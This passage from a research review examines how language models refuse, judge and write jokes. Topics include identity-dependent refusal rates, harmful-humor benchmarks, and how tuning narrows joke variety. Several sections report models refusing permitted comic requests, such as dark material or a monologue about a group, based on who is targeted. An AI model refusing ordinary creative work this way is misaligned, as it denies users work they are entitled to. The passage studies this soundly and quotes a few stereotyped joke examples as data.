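where RR(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B when the request names no speaker. A positive value means that naming the speaker made the model refuse more often.

GPT-4o refused skinny people's jokes about fat people 43.75 points more often than fat people's jokes about skinny people. The target accounts for this whole gap, because naming the speakers narrowed it by 8.75 points. Naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25. With no speaker named, the gap must therefore have been 52.5 points.

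The same is probably true of most other pairs. Testing five models on the 88 combinations in which the speaker and target belonged to different groups gives 440 speaker effects. Only eight were significant increases, fewer than the eleven or so that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the models protected some targets more than others, but poor evidence that they refused more often because the speaker was privileged.

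Naming a speaker from the target group clearly reduced refusals. GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about fat people fell by 45 percentage points when the speaker was fat, and its rate for jokes about White people fell by 33.75 points when the speaker was White. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini showed similar drops for most groups, and Grok for only a few. This matches what Thai and colleagues found in people. A ranking of groups alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, since refusals also fell when wealthy and White speakers joked about their own groups.

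### One joke, two intentions

In their second task, Kim and colleagues gave the models finished jokes, so there was nothing to refuse. Each prompt said that one person told the joke to another, such as a wealthy person to a poor one. The models had to label the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain, and the style as friendly, aggressive, self-enhancing or self-defeating. The researchers used 400 jokes that mentioned no social group and 737 that disparaged one. They replaced Grok 4 with a faster version, Grok-4-fast.

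A malicious answer scored +1, an uncertain one 0 and a benign one −1. For a set of jokes H, the bias score is the average change when the two people trade places:

B_diff(A, B) = (1/|H|) Σ [V(A→B) − V(B→A)],

where V is the score for one joke and the sum runs over all the jokes in H. For the jokes that mentioned no group, the models saw malice 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person was talking to a physically disabled one, and 21.4% of the time in reverse. If they never answered "uncertain", each joke that switched from benign to malicious would add two points, so the score would be 2 × (0.462 − 0.214), or about 0.50. The reported score is 0.501, so the models can hardly have used "uncertain" at all.

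The same wording may have meant different things depending on who was speaking to whom. "You dance like a dropped tray" mentions no group, yet it becomes a joke about disability when the listener uses a wheelchair. Some of the difference may therefore come from sensible readings of the joke's subject. That explanation works less well for wealth, where the models attributed malice 51.5% of the time when a wealthy person was talking to a poor one and 31.2% when the roles were reversed.

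The bias was larger for jokes about a third group. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models labeled it malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when a Black speaker told it to a White listener. Averaged over all identity pairs, the bias ranged across models from 0.07 to 0.20 for jokes that mentioned no group and from 0.29 to 0.39 for jokes about a third group. Kim and colleagues argue that the identities of the speaker and listener shouldn't affect how a model judges a joke about somebody else. This is debatable, because a Black listener might reasonably wonder how a White acquaintance who jokes about Chinese people talks about Black people.

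The humor styles the models assigned to jokes are better evidence of stereotyping. The models called a joke self-defeating 27.5% of the time when a poor person told it to a wealthy one, and 14.4% of the time when the roles were reversed, although the jokes had nothing to do with money. A norm against punching down wouldn't explain why a poor speaker seems to be disparaging himself, though it might explain why a wealthy one seems crueler.

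### The listener's reaction

The third task tested what effect a joke would have. A model played the listener and wrote a reply, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 for warmth toward the joke and awareness of possible offense. The speaker and listener differed either in one respect, such as race, or in ten at once.

Across 118,000 replies, acceptance averaged 3.07 when a privileged speaker addressed a marginalized listener and 3.65 when the roles were reversed. Awareness of offense averaged 3.57 and 3.06, respectively. Kim and colleagues call this a difference in predicted social harm, but the scores measure only how an imaginary listener replied and don't measure any harm that followed. Grok-4-fast had the largest difference in acceptance of the five models (3.60 against 4.39), although Grok 4 had mostly treated the two directions alike when writing jokes. Because these are different versions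 of Grok, the contrast is only weak evidence that a model's willingness to write jokes can differ from its judgment of how people take them.

Acceptance also depended on the relationship between speaker and listener. When the speaker was privileged and the listener marginalized, it averaged 3.41 between friends, 3.17 when a boss joked to a subordinate and 2.67 when a subordinate joked to a boss. The order was the same when the speaker was marginalized and the listener privileged.

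A simple rule against punching down would predict the reverse for the two workplace relationships. Kant and Norman cite a survey in which people were more likely to see a sexual or sexist joke as harassment if it came from a manager than from a coworker. However, the boss in Kim and colleagues' task heard the joke and was not necessarily its target, and being too familiar with the boss breaks a separate norm. The models may have applied that norm or just written bosses as stiff characters.

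### Unfairness or a shared norm?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models apply fixed social hierarchies and treat identity as a stand-in for harm. They argue that this can be unfair both to the people it penalizes for who they are and to those it treats as weak. They still want models to consider context, and they accept that the same words can mean different things from different people. But they think a model with little evidence should say that it is unsure.

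The other reading is that the models have learned from people that mocking the powerful is more acceptable than mocking the weak. On this view, treating both kinds of joke alike would be the mistake, at least for predicting how people react. The studies of human audiences support this reading, but they used different jokes and questions, so they can't show whether the gap in how the models treat the two kinds is about the right size.

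To decide between the two, researchers would need people's answers to the same questions. They could show people Kim and colleagues' jokes with the same speakers and listeners, but show each person only one direction so that nobody notices the swap. If people's bias score for wealthy and poor speakers were also about 0.4, the models would match a human norm. If it were 0.1, they would exaggerate one, and if it were zero, the bias would be the models' own. The participants would have to span the political range because people disagree so much about such jokes.

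The study has no such baseline. One annotator checked which replies were refusals, and three others scored some of the imaginary listeners' replies. The three also gave lower acceptance scores when the speaker was privileged (2.36 against 3.14). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that humans and models share the tendency, but the annotators rated how warmly a model's character took the joke, not how they would have taken it themselves.

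If the models matched people perfectly, that would show only that the models had learned a norm people apply. It wouldn't show whether they are fair, because people can be unfair too.

### Harmful jokes with no named speaker

Most tests of harmful humor leave the speaker out and give each joke a single label. *Harm or Humor* does this for 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 short videos, in English, Arabic or, for some videos, no language. Seven annotators, all native Arabic speakers fluent in English, labeled every item. The majority decided whether it was safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful, where implicit harm is harm that has to be inferred. The models then had to say whether each item was harmful.

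GPT-5.2 did best on written jokes, with an F1 score of 90.2 out of 100 in English and 83.1 in Arabic. The table shows the share of harmful items it caught.

| | Explicit harm | Implicit harm |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Arabic text | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| English memes | 88.5% | 49.7% |
| Arabic memes | 47.4% | 42.0% |

The lower scores in Arabic don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 knows less about what offends Arabic speakers. The Arabic jokes are in several dialects and differ in kind from the English ones, which are mostly puns and wordplay. The model may also often have failed to read the text in the Arabic meme images.

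A high catch rate alone also doesn't show that a model can tell harmful jokes from safe ones. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, caught 92% of the implicitly harmful Arabic jokes and 98% of the explicit ones. But it was right about only 55.8% of all the Arabic jokes, which implies that it also flagged about three-quarters of the safe ones. Similarly, a program that called every video harmful would be right 86% of the time, while GPT-5 Pro, the most accurate model, was right 69% of the time.

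GPT-5.2 mistakenly flagged the pun "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes" as body shaming. It seems to have reacted to the word "fat", although the joke applies it only to computers. It also passed a joke about crossing human and goat DNA, having missed the hint of bestiality, which no single word reveals.

Another of GPT-5.2's mistakes depends on how "harmful" is defined. Annotators had labeled a pun about a penis having its ups and downs harmful, but GPT-5.2 labeled it harmless, with the explanation that it contained innuendo but demeaned nobody. The paper defines harmful jokes in one place as those that use a sensitive theme to demean or target someone, and in another as those with a sensitive theme that could cause discomfort. GPT-5.2's label was wrong by the second definition but arguably right by the first.

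### Jokes at the office

Shafiei and Saffari (2025), in *Not All Jokes Land*, studied 304 workplace jokes written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two men with industry experience classified each joke as offensive, mildly inappropriate, neutral or wholesome, and a third settled disagreements. Five models then did the same in November 2024, though neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified its own jokes.

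Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average F1 score of 0.73 on GPT-4o's jokes, while GPT-4o scored 0.60 on Claude's. Llama-3.2-1B beat the far larger Qwen2.5-72B on both sets, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how each model used the four labels. On GPT-4o's jokes, Qwen recognized the wholesome ones almost perfectly but scored 0.05 on the neutral ones and zero on the offensive ones. To score so high on wholesome jokes and so low on neutral ones, it must have called most of the neutral jokes at least mildly inappropriate. It may have seen differences between jokes but drawn the lines between labels in different places than the two annotators did.

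In one joke the annotators labeled offensive, deadlines in "our Italian office" are only suggestions, like speed limits in Sicily. Qwen and Llama labeled it neutral. The speaker is unspecified and could be an Italian complaining about her own colleagues or a manager at a foreign headquarters. Results from Thai and colleagues suggest that people would accept the joke more readily from the Italian. Asking who was speaking would have been a better response than any of the four labels.

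### Judging a person by more than a label

Kim and colleagues' prompts describe the speaker only with labels such as "wealthy" or "Black", and with ten of them at most. A model could apply even the allowance for joking about one's own group without judging the individual, by checking whether two labels match. The experiments show that labels affect the models' answers, but not that the models would ignore better evidence about a speaker. However, the models' reluctance to answer "uncertain" suggests that they were too ready to judge without such evidence.

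A follow-up could supply that evidence. Kant and Norman suggest that a joke about blind people may seem more benign from a sighted person if the listener knows that the speaker is close to someone blind. A researcher could give models and people the same joke from two men. One is sighted and has read to his blind brother every evening for years. The other is blind and has just told a friend that blind people are a burden and that he avoids them. A model that relied only on whether the speaker was blind would rate the sighted man's joke as more malicious, while one that also used what each man had said and done would probably give the blind man's joke the higher rating. People's answers would show whether they also find the blind man's joke more malicious.

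## Writing jokes: what tuning changes

When a chat assistant writes a dull joke, the cause may be what it learned from text or how its developers tuned it afterwards. Comparing the base model with its tuned version can separate the two causes. Researchers have mostly made this comparison with other kinds of writing, such as poems, stories and answers to factual questions. Studies of jokes have mostly looked at tuned models alone.

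### Loss, restriction and narrowing

Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about a dinner guest. The base version writes about a guest who brings a bottle of wine and takes it home because nobody opened it. The tuned version writes about a guest so polite that he thanks the chair.

Tuning may have caused a loss, in which the model no longer has information about the norm that a guest can't take back a present. It may instead have caused a restriction, in which the model still has the information but avoids writing about people who behave badly. Or it may have narrowed the model's range to a few common choices, and the polite guest is one it gives to nearly everybody.

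| | Explaining jokes that break the norm | Writing jokes on request | What should bring the missing jokes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The tuned version does worse than the base version | Fewer jokes use the norm, or the breach makes no sense | New training on the norm |
| Restriction | Both versions do about equally well | Jokes about sensitive breaches disappear, but others remain | Permission, or a role in which such jokes are normal |
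| Narrowing | Both versions do about equally well | The same few jokes recur, even on harmless subjects | A request for many different jokes at once |

All three predictions could be true of the same model. They are also hard to test, because a base model asked for a joke may respond with more requests. A fair test gives the base and tuned versions the same text to continue, such as a page of numbered jokes that breaks off after "A dinner guest".

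### Twenty-five templates

Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT for *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) reports that 90% of those jokes repeated 25 templates, an average of about 36 uses each. We would expect a result like this if tuning narrows the range of jokes a model writes. But the jokes weren't compared with a base model's, and popular jokes are common in ordinary text, so ChatGPT could have repeated the same ones before tuning.

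A more recent example suggests that tuning can produce such a stock of jokes even without preference training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) gave the base model Mistral-12B only instruction training, on about 52,000 requests and responses. They then asked it for a funny joke ten times. Four of the answers were that a chicken went to a séance to get to the other side, and three were that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Another language model had written the training examples, so Mistral may have learned the jokes that model produced most often.

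Klypa and Cherednichenko trained a second copy with a method that gives more weight to rarer patterns in the examples. This copy repeated itself much less, though some of its jokes made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight "because they have nine lives." The comparison is only an illustration, with a handful of answers from each copy and none from the untrained model.

Nearly all the first copy's jokes are puns. The one that comes closest to involving a social norm is about a fish that hits a wall and says "Dam!", which depends on knowing that people are not supposed to swear. A model could know every rule about dinner guests without needing any of them to tell the séance joke.

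### Twenty comedians

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) asked professional comedians what they thought of tuned models as writing partners. Twenty comedians who already used AI in their work took part in three-hour workshops, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the others online. They spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience.

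The models averaged 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Many of the comedians found them useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but supplied the funny parts themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

Some complaints were about refusals. A comedian who writes dark material said the model stopped helping because it seemed to treat the comedian as suicidal. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion, while a third found that the model would write one from the perspective of a white man. These are anecdotes, and a monologue about a group is a different request from one in a character's voice. But they match the later finding that models' refusals depend heavily on the identity of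 the joke's target.

The refusals are evidence of restriction, but the blandness is harder to explain because a model could write bland jokes for any of the three reasons. One comedian suggested something like a lack of knowledge, saying that the model "had no idea how to punch up or punch down". Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and asked about these topics in the discussions, which may have encouraged such answers.

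Other audiences have rated machine-written jokes more favorably. Dogra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz in which people rated jokes by GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, about as highly as jokes by humans. A professional looking for new material for a show may well want something different from a member of the public reading one joke. Someone who has never heard the joke that atoms make up everything may enjoy it, and would notice the repetition only after asking for a second joke.

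### How ratings favor familiar jokes

That difference may help explain how preference training narrows a model's range. Raters see only a few answers at a time, so they have no reason to mark down a joke that the model often repeats to other people. They also seem to like familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

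A formula shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of preference training, in which the model seeks high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For an answer y with reward r(y), it is

P_tuned(y) = P_base(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that raters find nine jokes equally funny but give slightly higher scores to familiar ones, so that r(y) = α log P_base(y), where α is the strength of the bias. The formula then becomes

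P_tuned(y) = P_base(y)^(1 + αβ) / Z.

When αβ is 3, the exponent is 4. If the base model tells the atoms joke 20% of the time and eight others 10% each, the tuned model tells the atoms joke 67% of the time and the others about 4% each. It can still tell all nine jokes, and no rater disliked any of them.

If tuned models keep the rarer jokes, a different request should bring them out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that this method recovered 66.8% of a base model's variety without new training. That recovery is hard to explain if tuning erased the rarer jokes, because it depends only on the wording of the request.

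Asking a tuned model to be more random in a single answer may work less well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models can state how often each answer should appear but don't produce the answers at those rates. It tried correcting this by telling a model how far its answers had strayed, with an example in which the digit 3 made up 94.5% of 200 answers. Although the example concerns digits, it illustrates how a model can produce a much narrower range of answers than it can describe.

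### Poems, stories and facts

The best paired comparison of creative writing uses poems. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with two tuned versions of it. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics. People compared pairs of poems, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred, and the researchers named one winner per topic for each quality.

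| | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, another tuned version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won all four contests, which would happen only about once in 81 times if the three models were equally original. Its winning coffee poem was about brain receptors, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and the morning. But people's preference for a poem had a correlation of 0.34 with its pleasantness and −0.08 with its originality, so training on such preferences would push a model toward pleasant poems.

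A similar pressure could spoil jokes. If benign violation theory is even roughly right, many jokes need something to be wrong, and the easiest way to make a text more pleasant is to remove it. For example, the guest who takes back his wine would become one who thanks the chair. This is an extrapolation from poems, though, and people who rate jokes may tolerate more unpleasantness than people who rate verses about coffee.

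West and Potts found that tuning also made models more predictable when they picked random numbers and played games. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often but spread its answers more evenly, so tuning exaggerated an existing bias. In a hiding game against an opponent who could calculate the model's most likely hiding place, the larger base model won 75.5% of rounds and Meta's tuned version won 31.0%.

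Klypa and Cherednichenko measured how much wording a model's ten endings to the same story shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. Instruction training raised the overlap from 11.4 to 26.9 for Mistral-12B and roughly doubled it for two other base models. A language model judge still rated the tuned models' endings higher in quality. Tuning may therefore benefit users who ask for one ending, with the overlap a drawback only when they want several.

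The narrowing can be very specific. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a tuned Google model, write 20,000 stories, instructed only to write a story, and half of them contained a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) traced the same habit in an open model to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. The repetition doesn't show that these models have forgotten other buildings. A similar search of tuning data for the séance and atoms jokes might reveal where the jokes a model repeats most come from.

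The clearest numbers come from factual questions, the task least like joke writing. Liu asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, each question ten times. The base version gave ten answers with roughly the same meaning on 1.0% of questions, and the tuned version did so on 28.5%. Repetition is less of a fault here than in joke writing, since a question about a capital city, for example, has one right answer. Tuning narrowed the answers of other model families much less, and one tuned version of Llama gave ten matching answers on only 0.5% of questions.

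These studies disagree about which stage of tuning is responsible. Liu blames preference training, because instruction training alone had little effect on the models in that study. Klypa and Cherednichenko got a large effect from instruction training alone, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that instruction training can make a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of one model that went through the same kinds of training, and found that one lost most of its variety in instruction training and the other in preference training. Knowing that a model has been tuned is therefore not enough to predict how its jokes will change.

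*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and found that tuning changed the style of fiction, including humor, more than that of newspaper or academic writing. It measured only features of style, so its results don't show whether the humor became less funny or relied on fewer norms.

### When a model can no longer tell

The evidence so far suggests that tuned models keep options they rarely use, but Dierking and colleagues found that training can do more damage than making options rare. They trained each model to give only one kind of answer to questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. They then told each model to follow the opposite principle.

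A model could fail by recognizing which answer fit the principle but not choosing it (a "won't" failure), or by not recognizing which answer fit (a "can't" failure). As training went on, all three models became worse at following the opposite principle. Most of the failures were of the "can't" kind, which is closer to losing an ability than to being restricted from using it.

The damage was easy to undo. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost completely lost both abilities and trained them briefly to match answers with principles. Both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept the preference from their earlier training. Some versions that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words. The earlier training had probably made the information harder to use rather than erased it, since a model would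 be unlikely to recover so fast if the information were gone.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about ordinary chat assistants, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models in one direction, while developers combine many aims. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had also already been tuned by its developer, so the experiment compares less tuning with more. Still, it gives a reason not to treat every bland joke as a sign of reluctance. If raters had marked down every joke in which a guest behaves badly, a model trained on their ratings might eventually have trouble recognizing which ending makes the guest rude.

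### Rewarding jokes for being funny

General preference training rewards many qualities besides humor, so rewarding humor alone might help. Ajayi and Mitra tried this with a small 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas. One persona, the Observer, focused on awkward unwritten norms. Another model ranked the jokes by funniness.

The researchers first trained the small model to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt. They then gave one copy preference training on pairs of better and worse jokes. On 400 new prompts, the copy trained only by imitation was rated 1,128 and the copy with preference training 1,124, which means the first would win about 50.6% of head-to-head comparisons. A second judge rated the copy with preference training higher, but again the difference was not significant. A variant of preference training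 that used all 24 jokes rated lower, at 1,071.

Preference training thus produced no clear gain, but it had little room to help because the first stage had already selected the best jokes using the same judge that supplied the preferences. That judge, a language model, agreed with the consensus of three human evaluators on 58.3% of 60 pairs. All three humans agreed with each other on only about a third of the pairs. The ratings didn't measure how varied the jokes were, so the result doesn't contradict the studies in which preference training narrowed variety.

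Another of their results suggests that a model's jokes are a poor measure of its knowledge. Ajayi and Mitra trained the small model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They blame the material, which the comedian wrote for live delivery. The extra training is unlikely to have reduced what the model knew about how people behave.

### Stereotypes in the punchline

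Dogra and colleagues asked whether tuned models use offensive material to be funny. They started with about 540,000 jokes from Reddit, kept those that a classifier labeled stereotypical, and removed the punchlines. They then discarded any setup that was stereotypical on its own and took 10,000 of the rest. Six tuned models with downloadable weights, from the OLMo-2, Llama and Mistral families, finished each joke five times after a plain request and five times in the style of each of 50 famous comedians. This produced about 15 million jokes.

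In one example, an OLMo-2 model punned on two meanings of "bar", a standard and a pub, to mock Irish people as drunks. The request didn't name a group or ask for a stereotype. This may be why refusals don't prevent such jokes, since a model that refuses based on the groups named in a request would have no reason to refuse this one.

The researchers scored humor with a program trained to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit. They report that stereotypical or toxic jokes scored 10% to 21% higher than others. Those figures appear to be the largest increases for single models. Averaged over the six models, the increase was up to about 7% for stereotypes and 6% for toxicity. The program's predictions correlated only at about 0.5 with real upvotes, and its scores may reflect Reddit users' taste for edgy jokes as well as what they find funny.

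A language model that sorted the jokes into "not funny", "amusing" and "hilarious" gave a similar result. It labeled 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. It also gave that label to 91% of mildly toxic jokes, 83% of severely toxic ones and about 62% of the rest. Because it labeled most jokes hilarious, its ratings don't separate them well, but the drop from mild to severe toxicity is what benign violation theory would predict.

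Human judgments point the same way, but with much less evidence. People had marked a separate set of satirical headlines, written by three other models, as funny or not. Stereotypes appeared in about 21% of the funny headlines and 13% of the others. Judging by the published percentages, that is 25 of 117 headlines compared with 21 of 158, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comedian personas had a modest effect.

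| Label | Who applied it | Plain request | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical | Language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic | Classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic | Language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

If tuning restricts offensive jokes, models should produce more of them when given a role in which such jokes are normal. In three of the four rows, the share of offensive jokes rose by four or five percentage points. But the models already produced many without a role, so tuning can't have been suppressing very many.

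For the plain request, the two measures of toxicity must have given different labels to at least 36% of the jokes, and neither measure is obviously right. When Dogra and colleagues had a language model check the serious headlines that the satirical ones were based on, it labeled about 82% of them toxic, so it probably counted grim subjects as toxic as well as insults. The increases may be more reliable than the levels, since a measure that is too strict will be too strict in both columns.

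The share of stereotypical jokes also doesn't measure how often models use stereotypes in general. Every setup came from a joke whose original punchline made it stereotypical, so the setups may have steered the models toward similar endings. Some models may also have been trained on the original jokes and reproduced their punchlines.

Memory might also explain an odd result about surprisal. Dogra and colleagues had expected harmful punchlines to be less probable, because tuning should discourage them. For the three models outside the OLMo family, surprisal did rise with the strength of the stereotype, from 2.65 to 2.75 nats per token. For the OLMo models it fell from 2.83 to 2.76, which makes the average token about 7% more probable. The researchers conclude that stereotypes are part of what these models have learned about humor. That is plausible, but the effect is small, and it doesn't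 show whether the models have also learned that people object to stereotypes, since a model can learn both that jokes often feature a drunken Irishman and that an Irish listener may be tired of him.

The last condition tests this more directly. Dogra and colleagues told two of the models to complete the jokes "without being offensive". The share of stereotypical jokes fell from 61% to 52% for OLMo-2-13B and from 61% to 44% for Ministral 8B. Toxicity hardly changed, falling from 48% to 46% for OLMo and from 27% to 26% for Ministral. The drop in stereotypes suggests that the models had some information about what offends people and had not been using all of it.

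Dogra and colleagues take the stereotypes that remained as a sign that harmful humor is built into what the models learned, rather than just a style they adopt. The models may instead have classified some stereotypes as inoffensive, as many people would classify a mild joke about the Irish and pubs. They may also have been poor at following the instruction while writing a punchline that fit the setup. Asking the models afterwards which of their own jokes would offend someone could separate these explanations.

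### Two meanings of "harmless"

Developers' written goals for their models also indicate what a restriction was supposed to achieve. Mirowski and colleagues discuss an influential early list of such goals from Anthropic, that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that the list does not account for creative work, where users may not want honesty and may have their own idea of what is harmless.

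A "harmless" joke can mean one that doesn't hurt people or one that doesn't show anyone doing something wrong. The joke about the guest and his wine follows the first rule but not the second. If raters apply the second rule when they compare answers, they will teach a model to remove the breach from jokes that nobody would have minded.

Newer documents go into more detail. Dierking and colleagues point out that a model that could follow any instruction could obey a document like OpenAI's *Model Spec* by working out which of its rules applies. Jokes make that difficult because the right rule often depends on who is telling the joke and who is listening. A document can also show only what a developer intended. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model refuses a harmless monologue because of a rule or because training taught it to react to certain words.

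### Which explanation fits best

Narrowing and restriction together explain the evidence better than loss does. Narrowing accounts for the 25 templates, the repeated séance and the lighthouses, none of which involve anything offensive. It also explains why asking for several answers at once restores much of the missing variety. Restriction accounts for refusals that depend on whom a joke is about. It may also explain why models playing a party game avoided cards about identity, though that could have other causes.

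The idea that tuning makes models lose knowledge of norms has the least support. Tuned models predict Americans' ratings of everyday behavior very accurately and can explain many jokes that they would be unlikely to write. They also use fewer stereotypes when told not to offend. But no study cited here has compared a base and a tuned model on jokes that depend on a norm, so a base model might know more than its tuned version. Dierking and colleagues' results make a partial or temporary loss a real possibility, especially for views or jokes that training consistently discouraged.

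Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to make. Klypa and Cherednichenko worked with the base version of OLMo-2-13B, and Dogra and colleagues with a tuned version. A researcher could give the base version the same 10,000 setups, each placed in a page of other jokes to prompt it to write a punchline. If the base version used stereotypes in 80% of its punchlines, tuning would have reduced stereotyping. If it used them in 40%, tuning would have increased stereotyping, perhaps because raters or training examples favored edgy jokes.

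The stories about Leo's wedding presents could test whether tuning removes a model's information about the norm, without asking the base or tuned version to write a joke or follow an instruction. The researcher would compare the probabilities of "Everyone laughed" and "Nobody laughed" after the ending in which Leo wraps his sister's own toaster and after the one in which he wraps her inhaler. A model that has the information should give laughter a much higher relative probability after the toaster. If that difference were as large in the tuned version as in the base version, but the tuned version still wrote only about polite guests, tuning would have changed what the model writes without removing its information about the norm.
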